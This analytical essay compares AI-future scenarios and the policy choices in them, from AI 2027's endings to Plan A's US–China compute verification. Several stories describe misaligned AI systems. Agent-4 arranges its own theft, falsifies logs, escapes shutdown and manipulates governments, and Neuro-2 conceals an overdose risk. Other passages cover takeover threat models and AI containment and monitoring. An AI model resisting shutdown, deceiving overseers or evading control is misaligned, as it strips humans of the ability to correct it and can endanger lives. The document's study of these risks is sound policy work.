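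Harms expects rivals to overtake any country that stops and goes back to older models. If both countries paused, he expects people who wanted to go faster to take the models abroad and start new projects. He thinks only a global moratorium is likely to work, and that getting one would be extremely hard. He also expects several American companies to be within two months of each other in early 2027, so no single developer would have a comfortable lead to use for safety work. Kokotajlo replied that the race was closer than he had realized, but that it was still reasonable to expect one company to be a couple of months ahead again within a few years.

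Harms gives no probability that the slowdown would work, and much of his case is a judgment about how leaders and institutions behave. His points about escape and training are harder to dismiss, because better leaders alone would not fix either problem.

### The case that humanity might survive the race

Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, argued in a July 2025 essay that the race ending makes killing everyone look too easy. In *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, Kokotajlo (2025) reposted the essay and replied point by point.

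Buterin objects that the leading AI system in the scenario gains godlike powers while everyone else's defenses barely improve. The race ending includes cures for cancer and even aging by 2029, and he argues that a world with such medicine should be able to defend itself against an engineered plague. He leaves aside how soon superintelligence will arrive and whether it is dangerous by default.

Buterin roughly estimates that cleaner air might reduce the spread of an airborne disease by a factor of 4, telling people immediately that they are infected by a further factor of 3, and a simple boost to the immune system by 1.5. Together these would reduce the number of people each infected person infects by a factor of 4 × 3 × 1.5 = 18, which he thinks would be enough to stop even measles from spreading. Devices that detect unfamiliar viruses in the environment would also make it hard to infect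 the world quietly, as Consensus-1 does. He is similarly optimistic about computer security, because developers could use superhuman bug-finders to remove flaws before releasing their software. People could guard against manipulation by using their own AI systems, running locally and acting in their interests, to check a cleverer system's output.

Buterin argues that an AI system that already held a powerful position might decide not to risk an attack that was likely to fail even partly. He doesn't claim that humans would win such a war cleanly. He also says that the defenses would work only if Consensus-1 didn't control local physical security everywhere, couldn't disable other countries' defenses by hacking them, and didn't dominate public information so thoroughly that nobody wanted to prepare.

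Kokotajlo replies that by 2030 nobody is left to build the defenses. Almost all the new technologies in the race ending come from misaligned AI systems at OpenBrain and DeepCent. These systems could fund many impressive defensive projects and leave out the ones that would stop them. To build those defenses, a rival system would have to be aligned and nearly as capable. He would be more hopeful if several American companies stayed within three months of the frontier, but he expects the extra work of aligning a system to set a company back by more than that.

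He also thinks that good protection against viruses and hackers would not be enough. France might secure its power grid and still lose to an army of robots and drones built by the combined industry of the United States and China. He accepts that a real takeover would probably be messier than the one in the story, which the authors kept simple partly to save space.

Tom Davidson, commenting on the post, thought that a defender six months behind could still act in time, since building physical infrastructure on the scale a takeover needs takes years. He suggested that OpenBrain's staff ask human experts for the best defensive ideas and treat it as a warning sign if their AI system had missed one. Kokotajlo doubted that suspicious employees could persuade enough of their colleagues, because a system that neglects the right projects looks much like one that has different priorities. Lukas Finnveden,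 another commenter, added that several misaligned systems might well cooperate against humans and share the gains, as they do in the race ending. Davidson replied that one of them might instead accept an offer from humans to inform on the others.

The disagreement is largely about how many independent developers with trustworthy systems would remain. Kokotajlo's reply is convincing within *AI 2027*, where there are none, but weaker for a world with several. It also shows a drawback of the slowdown ending, in which the merger keeps OpenBrain ahead of China but removes the companies that might have built defenses if Safer-4 had turned out to be misaligned. Buterin notes that even after the committee chooses safety, human survival depends on one superintelligent mind staying aligned. Davidson sees this as a reason to oppose merging all development into one project.

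Under both critiques, the outcome depends less on the vote. Harms considers survival after a slowdown less likely than the scenario implies, and Buterin considers survival after a race more likely. Buterin still favors slowing down, partly because it would give people more time to build defenses.

### Survival under the rule of a few

Even if every condition up to China's restraint is met, the slowdown ending leaves the 10 to 20 people on the Oversight Committee in control of the most powerful AI systems. Kokotajlo and Lifland compare the committee members to the "Conditioners" in C. S. Lewis's *The Abolition of Man*, people with the power to shape all later generations as they please. In the race ending, Agent-4 and its Chinese counterpart have this power instead.

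Dictators have always needed soldiers, police and officials, who can refuse orders or change sides. The AI Futures Project argues that a ruler with obedient AI systems could replace all of them, including the people who had helped him take power. If the Spec told the systems to obey the chief executive, he could order them to make the next generation secretly loyal to him, probably without breaking the law. He would not have to think of himself as a usurper. An executive might act for fear that the President would claim the systems first, while the President might feel justified because nobody had voted for the executive.

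The committee could also give up its power. If its members disagreed, the AI systems would not all serve one side, and Congress could gain real influence. A larger group is also more likely to include people who care about outsiders. But some members might fear that sharing power would let superintelligent investigators uncover their past crimes. Others might choose to take over because their AI systems could make it very low-risk. The takeover might involve no violence, and elections could even continue while the systems steered public opinion. Sharing power with the American public would still leave out most of humanity. When the committee considers rewriting the Spec to balance everyone's interests, it can't settle whether "everyone" means all humans or only Americans, and mostly avoids the question.

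The slowdown ending is a success if only extinction and AI takeover count as catastrophes. Koessler and Schuett use a wider threshold, under which a permanent seizure of power would plausibly qualify even if nobody died. By that standard, the vote to slow down avoids an AI takeover but leaves open whether the committee will keep its power permanently. Suppose that humans keep control after half of all such votes, and that the committee keeps its power in half of those cases. The chance of avoiding both outcomes would then be 25%.

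Slowing down also makes a human dictatorship possible, which can't happen in the race ending because no human controls the AI systems. Most people would still prefer a dictatorship, especially a comfortable one, to extinction. But someone who considered permanent dictatorship nearly as bad as extinction would see much less value in the vote unless it came with limits on the committee's power.

Some measures reduce the risks of both misalignment and a seizure of power. Readable reasoning, for example, helps people detect misaligned systems and systems with secret loyalties. The merger, by contrast, helps OpenBrain stay ahead of China by putting more power in fewer hands. The AI Futures Project suggests several safeguards against a seizure of power. Developers could train military AI systems to obey the law and stay out of genuine constitutional crises, and train automated researchers to refuse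 to secretly change a successor's goals. They could also give many people access to the same capabilities and allow the most powerful systems to run only under broad supervision. These safeguards would be needed early, because the committee's members would probably have settled who was in charge by the end of 2028. The rules the committee adopts in November 2027, on who may change the Spec and who can read whose conversations, may therefore affect who ends up in power more than the October vote does.

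## Which other changes alter how the story ends?

*AI 2027* varies one decision and keeps everything before it the same. Other scenarios change the starting conditions, branch on a technical fact that nobody chooses, or vary half a dozen factors at once. In several of them, a vote to stop using a suspect AI system would come too late, achieve little, or never happen.

### Three American companies and a system that resists shutdown

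*What happens when superhuman AIs compete for control* starts from two changes. OpenBrain has two strong American rivals, NeuroMorph and Elaris Labs, which enter 2027 only a month behind it. Agent-4, which OpenBrain shuts down without a fight in the slowdown ending, now resists. The author kept the 2027 dates to make the effect of these changes easier to see. He thinks the events are the most likely course from this starting point. Kokotajlo and Lifland, who helped choose them, broadly agree that they are at least plausible.

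OpenBrain and NeuroMorph both adopt neuralese. Elaris experiments with it but finds that neuralese makes it harder to catch *reward hacking*, in which a model earns its training reward without doing what its developers wanted. Elaris values its reputation for reliability, so it sticks with written reasoning for now. China steals Agent-2, as in *AI 2027*.

The companies compete for revenue and investment, which pushes them to release powerful models early. A hospital network asks NeuroMorph's Neuro-2 to update the software that dispenses medication. The model removes a safety check to make the program faster, and four intensive-care patients die. Its logs show that it had identified the risk of overdoses and didn't report it to the engineers. After protests in several states, Congress requires developers to give the Department of Energy their most advanced models for testing, and authorizes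 $1.5 billion for research on understanding and controlling AI. NeuroMorph raises the share of its computing power that goes to safety from 4% to 9%, while OpenBrain stays at 3%. Elaris uses NeuroMorph's findings to build Elara-3, which reasons in neuralese but is mostly aligned.

Agent-4 appears in September and foresees that OpenBrain might shut it down. If it escaped alone, it would have little computing power and no allies, so it lets Chinese hackers steal it, which it can do because it handles much of OpenBrain's cybersecurity. DeepCent gives the stolen copy to its own model, Deep-1, to study. Deep-1 is also misaligned, and the two systems secretly join forces. Each is so involved in the other's work that neither can seize power alone.

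In October the safety team's memo leaks, and NeuroMorph merges into Elaris. The President orders Elara-3 and Agent-4 to test each other's alignment. Agent-4 has already tampered with its logs, and it draws attention to whatever looks suspicious in Elara-3, so human experts find the results ambiguous. They conclude that a misaligned model this capable could probably resist retraining, which rules out the quick fix that OpenBrain tries in the race ending. The President has Agent-4 shut down because it is more likely than not to be misaligned. DeepCent also freezes its copies of Agent-4, but by then Agent-4 has sent itself to cryptocurrency-mining farms and small datacenters around the world.

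In November Agent-4 publishes its own weights online. It writes to the leaders of several dozen countries, claiming that the United States shut it down for refusing to serve American dominance. Washington transfers most of OpenBrain's computing power to Elaris and offers other governments a share of 15% of America's AI computing power if they let inspectors check their datacenters for Agent-4. Close allies also get limited votes on the Oversight Committee. More than a dozen countries, including Russia, India and Brazil, reject the offer and start using Agent-4. It secretly helps criminal gangs, which makes governments keener to use it against crime. It also gains control of weapons, some handed over willingly and some hacked. Even so, Agent-4 and its Chinese partner, now called Deep-2, estimate that they have only a 10% chance of taking over the world, and Elara-3 will soon overtake them.

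In December Iranian drones hit an Elaris datacenter in the United Arab Emirates, and Russia and China warn that further American progress could justify a nuclear response. Elara-3 persuades the White House to negotiate. The misaligned systems, Deep-2 and Agent-4, offer to leave Earth alone in return for most of the rest of the universe. Deep-2 gets 50%, Agent-4 gets 25%, and Elara-3 looks after the remaining 25% for the United States and its allies. Deep-2 and Agent-4 get more than their strength would justify because they know that Elara-3 wants to avoid the deaths a war would cause.

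The public sees only an arms control treaty. For the first few months, the signatories have to shut down about 90% of the world's AI computing power and cut the fast connections between the remaining chips, because inspectors have no less drastic way to rule out the training of a new model. By the end of 2028, most of the world's AI chips run Consensus-1, which enforces both the treaty and the secret bargain. Humanity survives and settles in space, but has given up three quarters of it.

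### Which changes drive the new ending

The ending is much like the slowdown ending, with a secret bargain, a public treaty and Consensus-1. The similarity surprised the author. He had tried one version without Consensus-1 and another in which it protected the interests of many countries, but both ran into problems. He says he doesn't know whether the similarity reflects something real or just his own lack of imagination, since he took the idea of Consensus-1 from *AI 2027*.

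He expects a close race to make companies less willing to slow down, to lead them to release powerful models sooner, and to produce a wider variety of models. The pressure to race makes catastrophe more likely, but he gives it little weight because OpenBrain already spends only 3% of its computing power on alignment in *AI 2027*. Early release helps because the hospital deaths prepare the public and the government to act on the leaked memo. Variety could help or harm, since it makes both aligned and misaligned systems more likely. In this story it helps because Elaris succeeds where OpenBrain fails.

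Competition therefore seems to explain why humans have an aligned system on their side, while Agent-4's resistance seems to explain why they have to share the universe. Two unwritten stories would test this. If Agent-4 escaped in a world without Elaris, humans would have no aligned system to overtake it, and its chance of a takeover would presumably be well above 10%. If Agent-4 accepted shutdown in a world with Elaris, Deep-1 would have no partner, and the United States could probably get much better terms.

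Other differences from *AI 2027* also make it harder to attribute the new ending to the two headline changes. The new story assumes that alignment is slightly easier, that the American government reacts more competently, and that AI persuasion matters more. Its author says Elaris succeeds partly because he is more optimistic about alignment than the rest of the AI Futures Project, so competition doesn't fully explain that success. He also chose to have the treaty hold, partly because that ending was easier to model. If it failed, Agent-4 and Deep-2 would attempt a takeover, and a world war would follow. One reader commented that four deaths would be forgotten within days, and guessed that it would take about 10,000 to shift public opinion. If so, early release would do much less to prepare society.

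Kokotajlo finds the pace of events a little too fast and the outcome a little too optimistic, though he says similar things often happen in the group's tabletop exercises. He also concedes that the slowdown ending is flawed in that Agent-4 "just rolls over and dies". That concession supports Max Harms's objection that Agent-4 would escape before the committee could stop it. In the new scenario, Agent-4 starts its escape as soon as the memo circulates inside OpenBrain, before the public or the President knows of the memo. Even an immediate vote to shut Agent-4 down might have come too late. Better protection against theft, set up months earlier by people who didn't rely on Agent-4 for security, would have helped more.

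### A branch that nobody chooses

Romeo Dean, who worked on *AI 2027*, wrote *A 2032 Takeoff Story* over three Sundays in late 2025. In the story, AI systems fully automate coding at AI companies in January 2033, almost six years later than in *AI 2027*. Progress is slower because companies struggle to find good training feedback for long, complicated tasks. They compete instead for users, who provide both money and data.

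The delay helps China. In 2023 it was about 15 years behind the Dutch company ASML in lithography, the process that prints circuits onto chips. By 2031 China mass-produces advanced chips with its own machines, and by 2032 it has 200 million robots, compared with America's 40 million.

The story then splits over which new kind of algorithm comes next. In the fast branch, an American company's AI systems invent brain-like algorithms that need about a thousandth as much data. The staff know these systems are misaligned, and the company doesn't let them work directly on training the new model. It spends two months working out how to teach that model to love humans. By July 2033 it fears competitors have found or stolen the same algorithms, so it starts training, and the model is superintelligent by the end of the summer.

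The new model loves people roughly as a child loves toys. It transforms the world and ends death from old age and disease, then loses interest and spreads into space. About a century later, its values have drifted so far that it converts the solar system, including Earth, into machinery for simulating worlds it likes better.

In the slow branch, the breakthrough lets AI systems keep learning while they work. Progress now depends on how many systems a country can deploy, which favors China. At a summit in late 2033, the two governments agree to keep humans in charge of military AI and to ban some biological and chemical uses. Both secretly break the agreement, and each knows from its spies that the other is doing the same. As China pulls ahead, the United States steps up its sabotage. China retaliates and blockades Taiwan, which cuts America's supply of new AI chips by 40%.

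In one scenario, China builds a superintelligence in June 2035, with the United States four months behind. The system still uses familiar neural networks, so a decade of alignment research applies to it, including ways to detect scheming during training. It obeys China's leaders, who give it control of nearly a billion robots. It builds defenses that can stop nuclear missiles, and the United States surrenders. China keeps at least 90% of the galaxies it reaches and gives the rest to the people of other countries.

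Dean says he doesn't think China is any more likely than the United States to prevent an AI takeover, though the endings taken together could suggest that the world is safer if China wins. A fast takeoff favors the United States, which starts with more computing power, and it also makes AI harder to control. A slow takeoff gives China time to catch up and researchers time to solve alignment. So even if the winner's nationality had no effect on the risk, takeover would be more likely after an American win than after a Chinese one, and a government that treated these conditional probabilities as advice would draw the wrong conclusion.

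The fast branch also gives reason to doubt that a short delay will be enough. The company does much of what OpenBrain's safety team asked for and still loses control. In the slow branch, alignment succeeds without any comparable pause. A pause could therefore help very little or hardly be needed, depending on an algorithm that nobody has discovered yet.

Dean calls the endings the weakest part of the story. Kokotajlo doubts the comparison with toys and asks why such a system would get bored. He suggests that a system that learns as efficiently as a human might also have values as changeable as a human's. After less than a year that feels to it like a century of new experiences, it could end up with values its makers wouldn't recognize. A reader of the slow branch argued that the United States could still deter China with cheap weapons that are hard to defend against, such as engineered diseases,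 which would lead to a standoff rather than a surrender. Dean has since become less confident about China's chip industry as well, and now gives it only about a 30% chance of advancing as quickly as in the story.

### Sets that vary several factors at once

A story with one branch can't cover worlds in which AI progress stalls or hundreds of companies have powerful models. The Centre for Future Generations' *The future of AI* presents five scenarios with two endings each. The scenarios differ mainly in whether AI research speeds itself up or levels off, and in whether one developer dominates or many compete.

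The Centre for Future Generations drew its nine yes-or-no questions from a list of 25 factors, keeping those that mattered for major decisions and were reasonably independent of one another. It left out public backlash, for example, because backlash mostly acts through other factors, such as the chance of an international agreement. One question is whether at least 20 countries and regions, including the United States, China and the European Union, adopt a binding agreement that restricts the most powerful models. Another is whether the American and Chinese governments launch huge projects to outdo each other.

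Expert reviewers changed some of the endings. The team had assumed that an arms race would lead to open conflict, but the reviewers thought the two countries might instead settle into a long, tense rivalry, so the team wrote both versions.

In the scenario *Plateau*, the story branches in 2027, when the leading company tries a final, enormous training run. In one ending, the run disappoints and AI stocks crash, but people get cheap, useful tools and time to adapt to them. In the other, the run succeeds, and four months later a rival called OmniAI publishes the weights of a similar model, with protections meant to stop people from retraining it for harmful purposes. A research group breaks these protections in December, and hackers use uncensored copies to overwhelm businesses and local governments. The successful run leads to the worse ending, but only because OmniAI publishes its model and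 governments decline to stop it.

The team left out futures in which powerful open models exist without large-scale misuse. It says such futures are plausible but that cases of misuse are more relevant to policy. Its work therefore doesn't show that publishing weights usually does more harm than good.

The British government has a similar set, the Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026). It updates five scenarios that the Office first developed in 2023 with more than 70 experts. For that first set, the team defined five uncertainties with two extremes each, which gave 32 combinations. It cut these to 13 that made sense, and experts voted for the five they found most varied and informative. The new edition rewrites the stories and scores each one from 1 to 5 on six scales:

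- **Capability:** how far AI improves.
- **Distribution and model access:** how many companies and countries compete at the frontier, and who can use their systems.
- **Security:** whether AI stays under control, and how much harm malicious users do with it.
- **Adoption:** how widely people use AI and how much autonomy they give it.
- **Labour displacement:** how far AI replaces workers.
- **Global cooperation:** whether countries agree on shared standards.

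| Scenario | AI in 2030 | What else happens |
|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | Better than humans at a minority of cognitive tasks | Limited use, few job losses, mostly effective defenses |
| Open Frontier | Same as Slow Burn | Open models nearly match closed ones; misuse is widespread |
| Augmented Growth | Matches most humans at most cognitive tasks | Allies share safety standards, and people still supervise most work |
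| Transformation Economy | Same as Augmented Growth | AI is generally safe but replaces many office workers |
| Take-Off | Better than experts at almost all cognitive tasks | An arms race; AI systems with hidden goals control critical systems |

Slow Burn and Open Frontier both score 1 for capability, but security drops from 4 in Slow Burn to 2 in Open Frontier, where AI is more widely available. Openness may explain some of the drop, but Open Frontier also includes a geopolitical conflict that disrupts supply chains, so comparing the two doesn't isolate the effect of openness. The problem is greater in Take-Off, which combines the most capable AI with weak security and little cooperation. A reader can't tell whether the same systems would still be dangerous without an arms race.

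The Government Office for Science leaves British policy out of every scenario so that departments can test their own proposals against each one. Other governments do act, for instance by agreeing on safety standards in the Augmented Growth scenario. The Office doesn't estimate how likely any scenario is, and it expects the real future to mix elements of several. Both sets are useful for checking whether a policy would work in very different worlds, but less useful for working out the effect of a single decision, because too many other things differ between the scenarios.

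### The view that no decisive vote will happen

Every scenario in which humans lose control assumes that AI can become powerful enough, quickly enough, for a few people's choices to matter enormously. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, rejects this assumption. They think superintelligence, as usually described, is incoherent. They expect AI to change the world about as much as electricity or the internet did, over decades, with people and organizations in control throughout. They call this forecast their median expectation and give no probabilities.

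Their main reason is that a better AI method has no large effect until someone builds a useful product from it and organizations learn to use that product, and both steps take time. Electricity brought few measurable productivity gains for nearly 40 years after Edison's first central power station, until factory owners redesigned their buildings and working methods around it. Narayanan and Kapoor also looked at about 50 uses of software that predicts people's behavior, in areas such as criminal justice and insurance. Most still rely on simple, decades-old statistical methods, partly because complex models fail in ways that are hard to foresee. A tool for predicting sepsis did well in its developer's tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics.

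They also think the outside world limits how fast AI can learn. The program AlphaZero taught itself chess within hours by playing against itself. Self-driving cars improved through a similar cycle of practice and data collection, but this took more than two decades because mistakes on the road can kill people. New knowledge about medicine or the economy also requires experiments on people, and societies won't let AI developers expand those experiments without limit.

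If this is right, no committee will face the choice in *AI 2027*, because no system used inside one company could threaten humanity within months. Narayanan and Kapoor think governments should focus on resilience, the ability to absorb and recover from shocks. They warn that drastic measures against superintelligence would make things worse if AI turns out to be a normal technology, since the main problems would then be familiar ones such as inequality. They don't expect the change to be easy. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, they say that "AI as Technology" might have been a better title for their original essay.

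Some of their evidence on adoption is now dated. They cite an August 2024 survey which found that 40% of American adults used generative AI, but for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. The Government Office for Science reports that ChatGPT grew from about 200 million weekly users in mid-2024 to around 800 million in late 2025. That is very fast growth, but the number of users is weak evidence of how much work they do with it, which was the point of comparing adoption with working hours.

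The main reply, the AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, disputes six of the essay's claims, including that advanced AI will spread slowly, that progress has strict speed limits, and that people can keep AI safe through control alone, without aligning it. In *AI 2027*, slow adoption outside OpenBrain would not stop the misaligned Agent-4 from building its successor. Agent-4 becomes dangerous before any hospital or law firm has used it, and its only user, OpenBrain, can adopt its own inventions immediately and doesn't need a regulator's approval.

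Slow adoption could still make a takeover harder. In the race ending, Agent-5 gains power because officials and generals quickly hand over authority and robot factories multiply within a year. If armies and factories changed as slowly as Narayanan and Kapoor expect, humans would have longer to notice that something was wrong. But if most AI research can happen inside datacenters, without waiting for the outside world, their examples from medicine and transport are weak evidence of how fast a company could reach superintelligence.

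*AI is Not Normal Technology*, another reply, accepts that AI's effects may be gradual at first but denies that this makes AI similar to earlier technologies. The two camps agree on some of the near term. *Common ground between AI 2027 & AI as normal technology* (Kapoor, 2025), a joint piece, describes AI as mostly a normal tool until strong AGI arrives, if it ever does. Evidence that AI is a normal tool today therefore can't settle which camp is right about what comes later.

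### Which decisions matter in more than one scenario

In the table below, "yes" means that a different choice would probably have changed the ending, judging by the events of the story. "Openness" covers both letting outsiders see inside a company and publishing a model's weights. *AI as Normal Technology* is left out because it has no decisive moment to compare.

| Scenario | Pausing internal use | Openness to outsiders | Security | Number of competing firms | US–China agreement |
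|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *AI 2027* | Yes: separates the two endings | Yes: a leak leads to the vote | Probably: theft keeps China close | Yes: a merger preserves the lead | Possibly: the President refuses a pause in both endings |
| *What happens when superhuman AIs compete for control* | Partly: Agent-4 has already escaped | Yes: public release and a leak prompt action | Yes: theft gives Agent-4 an ally and a way out | Yes: a rival builds an aligned system | Yes: a treaty averts a likely war |
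| *A 2032 Takeoff Story*, fast branch | No: a two-month delay fails | Not tested | No: the weights stay safe, but control fails | Possibly: fear of rivals ends the delay | Not tested |
| *A 2032 Takeoff Story*, slow branch | Not tested | Not tested | Possibly: spies bring China the new method | Not tested | Possibly: both sides break a limited deal |
| Centre for Future Generations | Not tested separately | Yes: published weights lead to mass hacking | Yes: broken protections allow misuse | Yes: one of two main variables | Yes: one of nine core questions |
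| Government Office for Science | Not tested separately | Possibly: open models go with more misuse | Scored as a result, not a decision | Possibly: part of the distribution scale | Unclear: AI is mostly safe with or without close cooperation in the middle scenarios |

Openness, security and the number of competing firms each change the ending in more than one scenario. Pausing internal use clearly changes the ending only in *AI 2027*, where the suspect system does not escape and the developer can replace it with three months of work.

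Openness and competition can each make the ending better or worse, though. Leaks and outside experts help people discover a misaligned system, while published weights help criminals or the system itself. A merger helps OpenBrain in the slowdown ending, but one a few months earlier in the three-company story might have eliminated the only developer with an aligned model. "More openness" and "fewer competitors" are therefore too vague to be useful policies. The effect of security is more consistent, since no scenario here ends better because someone stole a model.

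This agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if the six rows were independent. Kokotajlo and Lifland worked on *AI 2027*, helped shape the three-company story and advised the Centre for Future Generations, and Dean worked on *AI 2027* before writing his own story. If all three overestimate how easily spies can steal a model, for example, the same mistake could appear in four of the six rows.

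## What would governments have to do to reach the ending of AI 2040: Plan A?

In July 2026 the AI Futures Project published *AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario in which the United States and China agree to slow AI development, delaying superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Unlike *AI 2027*, it is a recommendation. Kokotajlo told Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, that the story assumes the American government does what he and his colleagues recommend. Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the text, explains in *Introducing Plan A* (2026) that other countries behave as the team thinks they really would, even when that means working against the United States. The team gives anything like Plan A only a 5–20% chance of happening.

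### A choice made before the emergency

In the story, 2027 and 2028 are much like 2026. AI companies grow richer and programmers spend more time managing AI agents, but nobody has fully automated coding. AI affects several professions, and a series of alarming incidents convinces officials that they are losing control of events. Alexander calls these incidents "Mythos moments", after Claude Mythos, an Anthropic model that escaped a closed test environment when the company told it to try. By the 2028 election, AI is the subject voters talk about most.

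Kokotajlo goes through a range of options for the next president in *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, an 80,000 Hours podcast interview from July 2026.

| Option | What the United States does | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Plan D ("do nothing" or "default") | Lets companies race to automate AI research, and puts AI in charge of more military and industrial work | Leaves no time to solve the problems this causes |
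| Plan C ("burn the lead") | Adds safeguards, but only as many as it can afford while staying ahead of China | Slows progress by a few months at most |
| Plan B | Does the same, and also sabotages Chinese AI projects | Risks a wider conflict |
| Plan S ("shut it all down") | Agrees with other countries to stop creating new models, while people keep using existing ones | The agreement may collapse before anyone is ready to resume |
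| Plan A | Agrees with China on slower, monitored development | Needs inspections, openness and years of cooperation |

In the team's short stories about Plans B, C and D, Washington negotiates with Beijing, but the talks fail because the United States won't let China verify American compliance. A president who wants more than a few months therefore has to accept Chinese monitoring of American datacenters.

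The committee in *AI 2027* votes when OpenBrain already depends on Agent-4 for its research, whereas the president in Plan A decides before AI systems can run AI research on their own. At that earlier point, no suspect system can interfere with the decision, and there is still time for diplomacy.

The earlier date also removes the need to solve alignment in about three months, as OpenBrain does in the slowdown ending. Kokotajlo now tells 80,000 Hours that three months is nowhere near enough. He expects alignment to take more than a year, and doubts that human researchers working alone could solve it in ten. Developers can't rely on testing for misalignment, because a capable system might hide it. They will probably change their methods several times on the way to superintelligence, and may have to stop and redo work each time. Some safety measures will also take extra time or computing power.

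### Finding and monitoring the chips

The agreement starts with a crude stopgap. According to *Executive summary*, hardlyworking1's reader's guide to the scenario, both countries declare their computing infrastructure, and the whole world temporarily stops training new models. Datacenters can keep serving customers with existing models, and monitoring only has to confirm that they do nothing else. Negotiators use the pause to work out a lasting system.

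The plan focuses on chips because inspectors can count them. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), a brief by scientific advisers, calls computing power one of the most promising points for verification. The most capable AI systems need large amounts of it, and governments can control where the hardware goes or modify its design.

New chips would be easier to control than existing ones. Only a few companies design them and only a few factories make them, all in the United States, China or countries that depend on one of the two. The US and Chinese governments would tell these firms to supply only licensed customers, and would send auditors. Most existing chips sit in datacenters that use as much electricity as a power plant produces, which makes them hard to hide. Sales records would help investigators trace the others. According to 80,000 Hours, about 99% of AI-relevant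 computing power is in large datacenters that countries could declare. Alexander cites an estimate from the scenario's supplement on covert projects that governments could track down 98.5% of existing chips.

Each country then moves the chips to licensed sites that the other may audit. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* describes how monitoring could work between governments that don't trust each other. Devices tap the datacenter's network and capture evidence of what the chips are doing. The operator has to commit to its records before it knows which ones will be checked. Inspectors then pick some at random and rerun those calculations on separate machines with no outside connection. If the results don't match, the operator has lied about what it was running. This lets inspectors tell training from ordinary use, or check that a site runs only approved models,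 without examining everything.

80,000 Hours estimates that the initial monitoring hardware would cost less than $10 billion, and that monitoring would add perhaps 0.1–1% to the cost of each new datacenter. If those figures are right, cost shouldn't be an obstacle. But the equipment isn't finished, and Alexander says it would take one to two years to get ready. Harack (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, also finds workable approaches, but cautions that some activities would be much harder to cover. Regulating AI-enabled mobile devices in weapons, for example, faces severe political obstacles. Plan A's figures are for large-scale training and use of AI in datacenters, so they wouldn't apply to an agreement about drones.

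### Open research and a rising ceiling

Training resumes once the monitoring works. Each country regulates its own companies, and there is no global regulator, but everyone can see what everyone else is doing, which the plan calls *total research transparency*. Datacenters that train models publish activity logs, which show how companies design their systems and what values they train into them. Datacenters that serve customers keep the customers' conversations private. If one government dislikes another's research, the two discuss it and may agree to ban it. *Total research transparency would be nice* calls this openness the "beating heart" of the plan because governments use it to decide what to regulate.

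Openness lets outside scientists look for dangerous practices and makes it harder for an executive or a president to give AI systems a secret loyalty. It also lets other companies and countries catch up, so no single project controls all the best systems. Companies still keep their model weights secret, because a covert project could use published weights to speed up its own research, and people could easily remove the safeguards that make a model refuse to help with a biological weapon.

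In the early 2030s, the two governments let companies train more powerful systems, up to a capability limit that they raise at the same rate in both countries. They try to get most of the improvement from larger training runs, which inspectors can measure, and to slow the invention of better algorithms. Other countries join in return for a share of the wealth, datacenters on their territory and access to the systems.

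The stock of chips would keep growing under the agreement, so if it broke down after several years, the race would resume with perhaps 10 or 100 times as much computing power and go even faster than before. Plan A therefore gives each country a way to disable its rival's new datacenters. One method is a kill switch that the rival controls. The other is to build in a third country, with China's new datacenters in Canada and America's in Mongolia. If the deal collapsed, American and Canadian forces would move to seize the Chinese sites, and China would destroy its chips to keep America from taking them. The roles would be reversed in Mongolia. The scenario calls this *mutually assured compute destruction*.

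### The long stop and the handover

In the mid-2030s, everyone stops development at what the team calls *top-expert-dominating AI*, systems as good as the best human experts in practically every profession, but cheaper and faster. Developers rely first on containing these systems, since they don't assume the systems are fully aligned. The datacenters' outside connections are so slow that copying a model's weights over them would take decades, and guards search people for storage devices. AI systems from other companies and countries watch for suspicious behavior and report it to humans, while teams of people and AI systems keep attacking the defenses to find weaknesses. Developers also keep the models' written reasoning readable, since they no longer have to race. Alexander says none of this would hold a superintelligence, so development has to stop before one exists.

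Researchers first try to make the expert-level systems honest enough to do real alignment research, then set huge numbers of them to work on it. Kokotajlo thinks a billion such systems, running at 100 times human speed, could plausibly solve alignment in a few years. Ideally, the systems would design a new kind of AI that people could mathematically prove safe. If they fail, the stop can continue indefinitely.

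In Plan A, the economy grows by about 85% a year in 2032 and 2033. Governments then limit growth to one doubling a year, so that neither country can quickly outgrow and threaten the other. They confine the fastest AI-assisted production to special economic zones that all parties monitor. In 2036 and 2037, only 8% of Americans have jobs. Everyone else lives on a *citizens' dividend*, which starts at $25,000 per person in 2033 and reaches $1.6 million in 2035, after adjusting for a steep fall in prices. The payment rises quickly because the government links it to computing power. Alexander calls this part a "pleasant fantasy", and even he finds it hard to say where the political will would come from. Plan A answers that AI advisers with good forecasting records would help voters and politicians see which policies work.

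Around 2040, when people are very sure that the AI systems are aligned, they give the systems the final say over matters such as launching nuclear weapons. Presidents and party leaders still make ordinary policy, but an AI system could stop one of them from starting a nuclear war. In the story, the systems begin building superintelligence soon afterwards. Alexander says this timing is only for the sake of the narrative, and that if the systems said they needed until 2100, people should wait.

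### Shutting down instead

If AI is this dangerous, governments could refuse to build anything more powerful. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), by researchers at MIRI, contains the full text of a treaty to do this. A coalition led by the United States and China would limit the size of training runs and restrict dangerous research until someone can develop superintelligence safely. People could keep using current AI. The MIRI researchers concede that their treaty would sacrifice some benefits and America's technological lead, hurt industry and financial markets, and risk exposing sensitive information to inspectors. They still prefer it because they consider a race to superintelligence more dangerous.

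The treaty is close to Plan S, which the AI Futures Project takes seriously. In the discussion of the project's announcement, one of its members told a reader that Plan S "might even be better than Plan A". Governments should stop if the agreement is stable and more capable systems would add more danger than help with alignment. They should keep going under supervision if the agreement is fragile and expert-level systems can safely speed up alignment research.

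The team expects even a well-run shutdown to collapse within a decade or so, perhaps into a more chaotic race. Alexander points to the START treaties, which limited American and Russian nuclear weapons for decades before Russia suspended its participation in 2023 and the last one expired in 2026. The nuclear agreement with Iran barely lasted two years. But this argument also applies to Plan A, which requires at least ten years of cooperation and requires more of both governments. Its advantage is a better chance of having solved alignment when the agreement ends.

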